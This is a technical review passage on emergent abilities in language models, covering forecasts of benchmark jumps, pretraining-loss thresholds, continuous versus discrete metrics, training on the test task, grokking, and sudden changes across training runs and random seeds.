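On four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 of the true pretraining loss, and often much closer. In the best cases, the method worked with models trained on a quarter of the compute needed to beat chance.

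An error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute, because loss falls slowly. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute, reducing a loss of 2.0 to 1.9 takes 2.8 times as much compute. At its largest, the error is therefore nearly as big as the fourfold range of the forecast. The method also predicts when accuracy will start to rise but not how high it will go. Still, it addresses the problem that Wei raised, which most other methods avoid by leaving out models at chance.

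*Item Response Scaling Laws*, by Truong and colleagues, instead uses easy questions to make predictions about hard ones. It borrows a model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer is

σ(*d*(θ − *z*)),

where θ is the ability of the language model, *z* is the difficulty of the question and *d* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Truong and colleagues found that ability rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of compute. A forecaster can extend that line, calculate the chance of success on each question and average the results.

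Suppose *d* is 1 and a model gets questions of difficulty 0 right half the time, so its ability is 0. On a question of difficulty 4, its chance of success is 1.8%, which a short test would probably record as zero. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to ability, the chance rises to 12%, then 50%, then 88%. Anyone who knew the difficulties could have predicted this apparent jump in scores on hard questions from the scores on easy ones.

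Truong and colleagues tested the approach on 6,612 saved versions of models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures. They estimated the difficulties from five of these mixtures. For the other 20, they used only 50 questions per benchmark to predict which mixture in each pair would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model.

These rankings were as good as those from the best two-step method on three benchmarks and better on four. On the other three, BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the method produced no useful trend because nearly all the questions were about equally difficult. Truong and colleagues also estimated ability from the easier half of a benchmark, used it to predict scores on the harder half, and reported consistently small errors. But their main results are rankings, and a method can rank two mixtures correctly while predicting both scores inaccurately.

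The method also has to estimate each question's difficulty from earlier models' answers. If no model has ever answered a question correctly, those answers show that it is hard but not how hard, so the method can't forecast success on a benchmark whose questions no existing model can answer.

Van Adrichem and colleagues avoid this limitation with their hints, provided that someone has written out the solutions. Their formula is an S-curve in

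β₁ log *C* + β₂*H* + β₃,

where *H* is the amount of help. It also has adjustable upper and lower limits and a floor for models that are still close to zero. Because compute and help appear in the same sum, one can stand in for the other. If β₁ is 2 for each tenfold increase in compute and β₂ is 5, then revealing 40% of a solution is worth as much as ten times the compute. A small model with that hint shows roughly how a model ten times larger would do without it.

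The two simplest kinds of hint show either the beginning of the solution or all of it with some words hidden. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the forecasts from both kinds and beat a standard S-curve in 17 of 19 comparisons, which covered GSM8K, AIME (a mathematics competition) and part of Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard questions). Across all their families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

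Some of that difference comes from the weakness of the standard curve, which had only two adjustable constants and always rose eventually to 100% accuracy. When fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted nearly 100% on AIME for the largest, which scored 12%. The forecast that used hints was off by 3 points. A forecaster would have rejected the standard curve's prediction even without hints, so comparing the hint-based forecast with one from a more cautious curve would have been a better test.

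The GSM8K forecast described in the previous section, which used help from a stronger model, depended on several copies of each small model, trained from different random starting points. The average error over nine forecasts was 3.3 points with the copies and 10.2 without them. Chance differences between small models can therefore spoil a forecast that uses a tiny fraction of the target's compute.

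### How far a smooth measure predicts the jump

Wei had suggested, as a test, using the accuracy and cross-entropy of some small models to predict a large model's cross-entropy, then converting that prediction into accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues did almost exactly this. Their average error was about 4 points on established multiple-choice benchmarks, which is close to what he asked for.

The same procedure fails if all the small models are at chance. Their task loss may be falling steadily, so the first step still works, but the second step has no rise in accuracy to fit. Suppose every model so far has scored 25% on a test with four options, and the lowest task loss is 1.2. An S-curve that starts to rise at a loss of 1.1 and one that starts at 0.6 fit these results equally well. The falling task loss shows that the models are improving, but not how much further it must fall before accuracy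 rises.

Forecasts of a rise from chance therefore use additional information, such as the results of fine-tuning or hints, or results from other developers' models. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe an earlier forecast for the same family of models. The family's small models were all at chance, so a researcher learned the relationship between loss and accuracy from outside models. This works only if someone else has already built a model that can do the task.

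Loss can even be a poor guide to which of several weak models is better. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that scored below 1% on AIME and seven that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. They ranked each group by loss on worked solutions and compared the ranking with the true order. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam. This was a hard test because the models were nearly equal. A model may also assign a low probability to a worked solution simply because it would write the solution differently. But ranking the models by a single attempt at each problem, with a hint, worked much better.

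There is less evidence on difficult tasks than on the older benchmarks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier scaling laws for benchmark performance had not been tested on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. The hinted forecasts for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam begin to cover difficult tasks, but the model families they use weren't built for studying scaling, and their members may differ in more than size.

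Most of the successful forecasts also came after the fact. Snell and colleagues tested their method on benchmarks where they could already see the rise. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose the shape of their formula after looking at results from models of every size, so the large models influenced the formula even though they weren't used to fit its constants. OpenAI registered its GPT-4 forecast in advance, but that forecast didn't cover a rise from zero.

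## Pretraining loss thresholds as another account of emergence

Forecasts from smooth measures fail when every small model is at chance, because the models' scores don't show when performance will start to rise. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and colleagues argued that the rise begins at a particular value of pretraining loss, whatever the size of the model. They also found that this threshold remains under continuous metrics, which is hard to explain if scoring rules create the jumps.

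They start from the view that model size is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the exam benchmark MMLU, although LLaMA took less compute to train. Meta had trained it on more text and filtered that text better. Pretraining loss reflects both the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it.

It isn't obvious that loss should predict performance on a particular task. A model could reduce its average loss by getting better at predicting recipes and football reports while learning no arithmetic.

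### One curve for models of different sizes

Du and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained the two smaller models on 3 trillion tokens each and the largest on 2.5 trillion. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and tested it on 12 datasets. These covered six kinds of task in both languages: factual questions, everyday reasoning, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams, and mathematics problems.

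The checkpoints of all three models fell on a single curve for each dataset when the researchers plotted scores against loss, but on separate curves for most tasks when they plotted scores against compute.

On eight datasets, scores rose steadily from the first checkpoint. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores gradually rose.

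A checkpoint from the middle of training can be a poor substitute for a finished model, because developers usually make smaller parameter adjustments towards the end of training. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 more models to completion, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. The results for these models also mostly fell on shared curves. But none of the models scored clearly above chance on the four datasets with a threshold, so the evidence for the threshold comes from the three long training runs.

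Other developers' models couldn't fill this gap. Du and colleagues read the losses and scores of four LLaMA models off published charts. On each of six tasks, most of the points lay on one curve shared by all four models, but the largest model scored lower than smaller ones at equal loss during the first tenth of its training, perhaps because the charts were smoothed. The Pythia models also followed common curves. However, Meta hadn't published LLaMA's curves for MMLU and GSM8K, and even the largest Pythia model scored at chance on both. Du and colleagues did find turning points in their own models' scores on three BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

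The agreement of four datasets on a threshold of 2.2 is also weaker evidence than it seems. The two versions of GSM8K contain the same problems, and C-Eval and MMLU are both collections of exam questions, so the four datasets are closer to two independent results than four.

### From a loss threshold to a size threshold

Under the loss-based definition that Du and colleagues propose, an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They write performance as

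performance = *f*(*L*) if *L* < η, and 0 otherwise,

where *L* is pretraining loss, η is the threshold, and chance performance counts as 0. The function *f* rises as loss falls.

To connect this with model size, they use a scaling law for models that read the same amount of text:

*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α.

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and *N*₀ and α are fitted constants. At the threshold, (*N*₀/*N*)^α equals η − *L*∞, so the smallest model that reaches it has

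*N* = *N*₀ × (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. Suppose *L*∞ is 1.7, α is 0.3, *N*₀ is 100 million and η is 2.2. The threshold is then at about 1 billion parameters. If performance below the threshold is simply 2.2 minus the loss, the results are as follows.

| Parameters | Pretraining loss | Performance above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.70 | 0 |
| 100 million | 2.70 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 2.20 | 0 |
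| 10 billion | 1.95 | 0.25 |
| 100 billion | 1.83 | 0.37 |
| 1 trillion | 1.76 | 0.44 |

The first three models score at chance although their loss falls steadily, so a forecaster who extended their scores would predict that the fourth would also score at chance. This matches the charts of 2022. But performance doesn't jump at the threshold. A model with slightly more than 1 billion parameters would score slightly above chance, and the rise looks like a jump only because the next model in the table is ten times larger. A loss threshold therefore explains one part of the original claim, that the rise was unpredictable, but not the other, that it was sharp.

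Using loss as the horizontal axis also can't have created the turning point, because a smooth change of axis neither creates nor removes a corner. Suppose the curve is perfectly flat on one side of the threshold and slopes on the other. Replacing loss with a smooth function of loss, such as the compute needed to reach it, stretches both sides by the same factor near the threshold, so the flat side stays flat and the other side still slopes. The advantage of using loss is that it puts models of different sizes on the same curve.

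However, real data can't show whether the curve has a true corner or only a tight bend. At 25% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points on MMLU's 14,042 questions and 1.2 points on the 1,346 questions from C-Eval, so a small early improvement would be undetectable. A flat average can also hide opposing trends on easy and hard questions.

Another problem with the definition is that every ability is absent at a high enough loss. An untrained model has a loss of about 11 and performs at chance on everything. The models may also have passed thresholds on the eight datasets with steady improvement before the first checkpoint, at around 43 billion tokens. Taken literally, the definition would then make those abilities emergent as well.

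Du and colleagues think the four datasets with a visible threshold are simply harder. They also suggest a connection with grokking, in which a small network goes from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples long after it has memorised its training examples. A language model might similarly master one pattern in its training text, such as addition, while still predicting the rest of the text poorly. They don't test this possibility.

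### The threshold under continuous metrics

To answer the mirage paper, Du and colleagues rescored the MMLU and C-Eval results with two continuous metrics, the average probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both metrics showed a turning point, as accuracy had.

The probability of the correct option is the more convincing of the two. Suppose a model ignores the questions and always gives the options A to D the same four probabilities, *q*₁ to *q*₄, which add up to one. If the correct answers fall evenly across the four letters, the average probability of the correct option is

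(*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ + *q*₄) / 4 = 0.25,

whichever letters the model prefers. Its average Brier score is

*q*₁² + *q*₂² + *q*₃² + *q*₄² + 0.5,

which does depend on those preferences and reaches its minimum of 0.75 when all four are equal. This is how Du and colleagues explain why the Brier score was already falling before the threshold. They count only improvement beyond 0.75 as progress on the task.

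However, a model with a Brier score worse than 0.75 may still have learned something. A model that puts all its probability on one option and is right 40% of the time is well above chance, but its Brier score is 1.2. The average probability it gives the correct option is 0.4, so that metric would show knowledge that the Brier score doesn't.

In an appendix, Du and colleagues reply to two papers that had found smooth improvement. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* found that the perplexity of correct options (the exponential of the average loss per token) fell smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues object that the perplexity of incorrect options also fell, and that the two perplexities separated only near the end of training. This is a good reply, and Wei and colleagues had seen the same pattern with LaMDA.

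Their reply to the mirage paper is more speculative. Schaeffer and colleagues had removed jumps from BIG-Bench tasks by using the Brier score. Du and colleagues count four such tasks, two with two options, one with four and one with five, and find some of the published scores surprisingly low for weak models. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. For *k* options, a model that spreads its probability evenly would then score (*k* − 1)/*k*², which is 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16 for two, four and five options. Against these baselines, only the largest model did better than guessing.

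If they are right about the scoring, much of the smooth improvement in the mirage paper came from models becoming less confident in wrong answers, though they don't report confirming this. Also, with only one model above the baseline, we can't tell whether improvement above that baseline was gradual or sudden.

More seriously, Du and colleagues didn't try a continuous metric on GSM8K. Exact match is most likely to hide gradual progress on a benchmark like this, where a model has to get several steps of reasoning right. They could have sampled many answers to each problem to measure low success rates, or tracked the probability the model assigns to worked solutions.

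Their own statistics suggest that progress on GSM8K began before loss fell to 2.2. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.80 on MMLU and −0.98 on GSM8K. If a share *s* of the checkpoints were at chance, their scores would be in random order, and the size of the correlation would be only about 1 − *s*³ even if all the other checkpoints were in perfect order. MMLU's correlation is consistent with 58% of the checkpoints being at chance, whereas GSM8K's allows roughly a third at most. The same models took both tests, so a shared threshold with flat scores at higher losses can't easily explain both numbers. Scores on GSM8K were probably already rising by amounts too small to notice on the chart. This would fit the forecasts by van Adrichem and colleagues, who used hints to detect smooth improvement in models that scored near zero.

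### A loss threshold for recall

In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) also looked for loss thresholds, using an artificial task with a naturally continuous score. They trained small transformers on sequences of points in five dimensions. Each sequence has its own hidden rule for turning one point into the next. They cut several sequences into pieces, mixed the pieces together, and put a label before each piece to show which sequence it came from. When a label appears again, the model has to continue the corresponding sequence.

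The model must remember what a repeated label refers to in order to predict the first point after it, but it can predict the second point without the label by recognising the sequence from the first. The researchers measured the squared distance between the prediction and the true point, so a close prediction scored better than a distant one.

The error on the first point stayed high for more than 10 million training examples and then fell sharply. The error on the second point began to fall much earlier. Larger models learned both skills after fewer examples, but models of different sizes generally learned each skill at about the same loss. In one version of the test, all four sizes began to predict the first point when their loss was about 0.065, and in another they began to predict the second point at a little over 0.1. (Loss here is average squared error, so these values aren't comparable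 with 2.2.) The exception was the smallest model, which in one version learned to predict the first point at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

This is good evidence that a skill can appear suddenly under a continuous metric and at a similar loss in models of different sizes. But the task itself may produce part of this agreement. The loss is an average that includes the errors on first points. A model that has learned everything except recall can't reduce its loss much further until it learns recall, so models of all sizes might start learning it at the same loss for that reason alone. This objection doesn't apply to MMLU, because exam questions are a tiny part of general text.

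Daniels and colleagues also tested checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on translation between English and Spanish, with two examples in each prompt. When the labels were just X and Y, the model's success on the first token of the translation jumped after about 50,000 training steps, while its success on the second token improved more gradually. When the labels named the languages, the model did as well on the first token as on the second. The same checkpoint, with the same pretraining loss, could therefore pass or fail depending on the labels in the prompt.

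### Knowing the answer and handling the test

Multiple-choice questions may cause a similar problem, since a weak model might know some MMLU answers but be unable to use the format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied how much scores depend on practice with a type of test. They define training on the test task as using knowledge of the evaluation during training, for instance by including question-and-answer data, and distinguish it from cheating by training on the test questions.

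They compared 56 models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using the formula

accuracy = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r*.

Here *C* is pretraining compute, *c*ₑ is the point at which accuracy starts to rise, *r* is chance accuracy, and *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The constant θ therefore measures the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

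The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The advantage of newer models fell to about half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Many older models that had scored at chance gained more than 10 points, while newer ones gained little.

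Two further experiments support the explanation that newer models had already had more practice. Fine-tuning only some of the older models recreated gaps of about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and further fine-tuning all of them removed the gaps. The researchers also tested ARC Challenge and HellaSwag in two formats. In the usual format, which compares the probabilities of the full answers, newer models had no significant advantage. When the prompt listed the options and the model had to pick one, as in MMLU, newer models did much better on the same questions.

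Emergence gradually disappeared with more training on the test task. Smaller models began to beat chance, and the relationship between accuracy and log compute became more linear. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the extra training works on MMLU, where changing the metric doesn't remove the turning point.

Snell and colleagues had also found that fine-tuned models beat chance at a higher pretraining loss. MMLU has no official training set, so they fine-tuned on its test questions and measured accuracy on its validation questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got their result with questions from other benchmarks, so the result doesn't require practice with MMLU's own questions.

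So 2.2 is the loss at which the models trained by Du and colleagues could use the knowledge tested by MMLU after seeing a few examples in a prompt. It can't be the loss at which a model acquires that knowledge. The format can't be the whole explanation, though, because scores on the reading test RACE, which uses a similar format, rose from the start. RACE supplies the article that contains the answer, so a model needs less knowledge to answer. The GSM8K result is also harder to interpret, because practice on 600,000 problems teaches mathematics as well as the format of the test.

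*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested a model's knowledge of facts in several question formats over a single training run. The model became competent at completing sentences and filling in blanks after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000. A negated form of multiple choice took 868,000 steps, and the model could verify statements only in a later stage of training. A loss threshold therefore depends on the question format as well as on the knowledge being tested.

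### When equal loss means equal ability

The value of 2.2 also depends on the tokenizer. If two models predict the same text equally well, but one model's tokens average four bytes and the other's average five, a loss of 2.2 per token for the first corresponds to 2.75 for the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes corrects for this, but differences in training data have no such simple correction. Du and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and suggest comparing models on a shared public text with a measure that adjusts for vocabulary size.

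Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which differences between models matter. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and measured loss on general text and loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The two were related by

task loss = *K* × (text loss − *E*₁)^κ + *E*₂,

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on each, and *K* and κ are fitted constants. Changing model size, the length of text the model reads at once, or the training settings had almost no effect on this curve. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture had a small effect, even when the researchers replaced a transformer with Mamba, a model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially.

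Their results for three models show the difference. Each model had about 420 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, or C4.

| Model and training data | Average text loss | Loss on MMLU | Loss on ARC Easy | Average task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 5.73 | 4.04 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 5.27 | 3.88 |
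| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 6.25 | 4.78 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on five collections of text but very different losses on MMLU. Llama and Mamba models trained on the same data have similar losses on MMLU. On ARC Easy, however, their losses differ by 0.46, almost as much as the 0.52 between the two Llama models, so architecture can matter on a single benchmark.

The study doesn't test the loss threshold, because it measures loss on the correct answer rather than accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that a Mamba model never beat chance on ARC Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the formula as closely as it did on other tasks. Accuracy can therefore stay flat even when the two losses are smoothly related.

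*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) named this idea the perplexity-capability correspondence. It holds that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities as long as their training data is the same. The paper relies on it to compare model designs using little compute, since a design that needs less compute to reach a given loss should also need less to reach any given ability.

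They checked the assumption on two transformer designs that differ in where they place the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. On several tasks, models of both designs with 4 to 134 million parameters followed the same trend of accuracy against loss. But they had to choose tasks that such small models could already do to some extent, such as ARC Easy, so the check covers tasks on which ability rises steadily. It doesn't show whether the two designs would rise above chance accuracy at the same loss on a harder task. Lourie and colleagues also warn that the correspondence between loss and accuracy breaks down when the training data changes, which agrees with the conflicting results on CoQA in Lourie's earlier study.

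Lower loss does not always mean better benchmark performance, even when models are trained on the same data. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two transformers trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and the other with 256 narrow ones. The model with fewer layers had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on benchmarks. The paper's own design, Keel, also did better on benchmarks than a standard transformer that had a slightly lower loss. These differences are small compared with the effect of changing the data, but in both cases, choosing the architecture with the lower loss would have meant choosing the one with worse benchmark results.

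*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found similar exceptions among models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Some had nearly the same pretraining loss but performed differently on later tasks, and in three of five groups of models, a lower loss sometimes came with worse performance. The paper is about plasticity, or how well a model adapts to further training, so its results don't directly contradict Du and colleagues. Du and colleagues limit their claim to models that answer from a prompt without fine-tuning, and cite earlier studies in which models with equal loss performed differently after fine-tuning.

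## Sudden changes that remain under continuous measures

The turning point at a pretraining loss of 2.2 and the kink in cross-entropy on the task of transliterating the phonetic alphabet are hard to attribute to scoring, because both appear under continuous metrics. Even so, for any jump there is some metric that removes it. If four models score 1, 2, 3 and 80%, replacing each score with its rank gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is a straight line. Within this group of models, rank is a monotone transform of the score.

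A fair test therefore needs a metric that researchers chose for some reason other than the shape of the curve. Loss and the probability of the correct answer both qualify. Under such a metric, three patterns would count as sudden changes:

- a kink across model sizes, where a flat or gentle trend suddenly steepens
- a rapid change within one training run, which takes up only a small part of the run
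- a split between runs that differ only in their random seed (the number that sets a model's starting parameters and often the order of its training data), with some runs learning a task, others failing, and few in between.

Sceptics can reply that a smoother measure may exist inside the model, that any rise looks steep if measurements are far apart, or that results from small models may not hold for large ones.

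### Opposing trends behind a flat average

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for kinks across 56 models from about 20 families. Their main score for a multiple-choice question is

−(1 − *q*)²,

where *q* is the correct option's share of the probability given to all the listed options. The score is 0 for a perfect answer and −0.56 for an even guess among four options.

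On MMLU, the correct option's average share of the probability assigned to all the options stayed flat up to about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs of training compute and then rose sharply. The sharp rise remained when Wu and Lo used the correct option's raw probability instead. On BIG-Bench arithmetic, the share rose sharply but the raw probability did not. On a set of questions in Persian, accuracy jumped, but neither continuous score rose sharply.

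To explain the flat stretch, Wu and Lo sorted the MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. As compute increased, scores on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then rose again, while scores on the hardest fell and then rose. The two trends roughly cancelled out until scores on the easy questions began their second rise, at about the point where overall performance began to rise sharply.

Wu and Lo suggest that small models are misled by distractors on hard questions. One question asks where heat "doesn't flow from". The smaller models assigned an average probability of only 0.18 to the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", and 0.29 to the option that would be right without "doesn't". But they also assigned 0.29 to "cold to hot ever", and overlooking the negation can't explain that.

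The sorting could create part of the pattern, because Wu and Lo measured difficulty with the same small models whose trends they plotted. Suppose three models perform at chance on questions with four options. The smallest and largest assign 0.25 to each option, while the middle one assigns 0.7 to an arbitrary option and 0.1 to each of the others. By chance, the middle model assigns 0.7 to the correct option on a quarter of the questions, and these are sorted as easy.

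| | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy" questions | −0.56 | −0.09 | −0.56 |
| "Hard" questions | −0.56 | −0.81 | −0.56 |
| All questions | −0.56 | −0.63 | −0.56 |

The table shows an inverted U, a U and a nearly flat average, although no model has learned anything. Sorting the questions with one set of small models and plotting the results of another set would show how much luck contributes. Luck can't explain the whole pattern, since the rise beyond the threshold comes from models that weren't used to sort the questions. The same procedure also produced no such shapes on ARC or HellaSwag, where performance improves steadily.

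Wu and Lo used the opposing trends to build a forecast called Slice-and-Sandwich. They fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, using only models below the threshold. They extended both curves to larger models, averaged them, and converted the result into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the small models. On MMLU, this forecast captured the rise, while an S-curve fitted directly to the small models' accuracy missed it. On arithmetic, the S-curve did reasonably well but didn't capture the acceleration. Wu and Lo compare the forecasts with the true scores on charts without giving an average error, so it's hard to say how accurate they were.

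The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of curves. Wu and Lo used a quadratic for hard questions and a polynomial of degree five for easy ones. A quadratic that first falls and levels off must eventually turn upwards. For the easy questions, degree seven didn't forecast well, degree three was too flat on the Persian questions, and degree five failed on MMLU when they cut off the data slightly earlier. They also found the threshold by looking at the larger models, which a real forecaster couldn't do.

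The objection about widely spaced measurements is much weaker for MMLU, with 56 models. But the models differ in training data as well as compute, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice with multiple-choice questions shifts the point at which MMLU scores rise. A kink across unrelated model families may therefore come partly from differences in their training data.

### Grokking and gradual progress inside a network

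Following a single training run avoids this problem, because the architecture and the source of the training data stay the same. The best-known sudden change within a run is grokking, in which a network learns to handle new examples long after it has memorised its training examples. Power and colleagues, who named it in 2022, found it in small networks trained on tasks such as addition modulo a prime number, which works like adding hours on a clock. Exact-match scoring can't explain the jump, because the loss on unseen sums also stays high and then falls rapidly.

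In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found smoother progress beneath the sudden change. They first worked out that a trained network did the sums by representing numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combining them using trigonometric identities. They then measured the loss at earlier stages of training, once with only those frequencies left in the network's output and once with those frequencies removed.

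With only those frequencies left in, the loss started to fall before the ordinary loss on unseen sums did. With the frequencies removed, the loss on the memorised sums gradually rose, which showed that the network was relying more and more on the general method. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network builds this method gradually alongside its memorised answers. Performance on unseen sums improves rapidly once training removes those answers.

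The sceptic is right that a smoother internal measure exists, at least for this task, and it shows that the mechanism didn't appear all at once. The network's answers still changed suddenly, however, and the measure couldn't have predicted that change, because the researchers had to know the network's finished method before they could calculate it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, points out that nearly all demonstrations of such early signs are retrospective.

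Another problem with the reply is that it could be made about any sudden change. Training changes a network's parameters by small amounts, so some internal quantity will always change gradually. A measure counts against a claim of unpredictability only if it can be used to predict when the ability will appear.

Internal measures of the same network can also differ in whether they show a sudden change. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) followed the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through 19 checkpoints. Two measures of its internal states jumped between training steps 256 and 512, while a third changed without a jump. The objection about spacing holds here, because 256 and 512 are neighbouring checkpoints and a change spread evenly over the steps between them would look the same on the chart.

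### Abrupt changes during ordinary training

More closely spaced checkpoints answer that objection better. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the correct next token on simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. These models have checkpoints every 1,000 steps for most of a 143,000-step run. The probability stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, less than 1% of the run apart.

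A steady rise in log-likelihood is unlikely to explain a jump in probability this fast. Such a rise could be hard to see at first, because probability is continuous but compresses values near zero. But suppose the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.8 in 1,000 steps, after 30,000 steps of training. That adds 3.7 to the log-likelihood. An untrained model starts at about −10.8, so the average gain over the whole period is 0.35 per 1,000 steps. The log-likelihood therefore rose about ten times faster than average during the jump.

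Baherwani and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. Transformers use attention heads to draw information from earlier tokens, and a head's attention pattern shows which tokens it draws on. The researchers took the patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the model had been missing these patterns and that the jump isn't only a result of how the researchers measured success.

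They mostly followed one prompt at a time, and the jump came at slightly different points for different prompts. An average over many prompts should therefore rise less abruptly.

The same averaging can hide jumps in the training loss. Suppose a model learns 100 skills at evenly spaced times, and learning each one instantly removes 1% of the avoidable loss. The total loss then falls in almost a straight line. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for finding such changes. The method splits the change in loss on each token into contributions from movement along different directions in the model's parameter space, then groups tokens whose contributions change at similar times.

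They tested the method on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a one, since at most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. When they split the loss by direction, 97% of the tokens in one group involved a carry. Of the groups found by their method, 36% showed a "hidden breakthrough", meaning a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. None of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

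The 97% is more convincing than the 36%. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve speeds up most, but every curve that bends, even gently, has such a moment. The count therefore shows when the groups' learning sped up most, but not that it was sudden. Choosing directions in parameter space also gives researchers some of the same freedom as choosing a metric. A sceptic who rejects jumps produced by one choice of metric has reason to be cautious about jumps that appear only along chosen directions.

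In Hong and Hong (2025), *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, the metric is a more obvious problem. The researchers trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds, and examined 30,000 characters of its output at each checkpoint. The training loss was smooth, but the average length of correct words jumped from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. A measure of how regularly correct words appeared rose sharply between epochs 230 and 250. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

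Hong and Hong describe their measures as continuous, but they first mark each word correct or incorrect by whether it appears in the training text. "Yo" is wrong and "you" is right, so the measure has a hard threshold, like exact match. They also usually had the model pick the most probable character, so a tiny change in probability could change the output. The original argument about scoring rules could explain much of this result. Tracking the probability the model gave to whole words would be a better test.

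### Different results from different seeds

If a model learns a skill quickly but at an unpredictable time, stopping several identical runs at the same point will leave some with the skill, some without it, and few with it partly learned. Baherwani and colleagues found this pattern among their smallest models, where some seeds never learned the repetition task. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned it, but at different times.

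Zhao and colleagues studied such splits with far more runs. They trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually over most of the range.

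This can make gradual progress look like a jump to anyone who trains only one model of each size. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Average accuracy rises by 18 points at each step. But a researcher with one run at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0 to 90%, which could come at any size after the smallest. In most other cases, the scores go up and down.

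Two clusters in accuracy alone would be weak evidence, because an S-shaped conversion can create them. If the log odds of success follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation above 1.41, the distribution of the corresponding accuracies has two peaks. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the highest loss on any token in the answer, and the two clusters remained. This loss is a continuous counterpart of exact match, since one bad token is enough to make an answer wrong.

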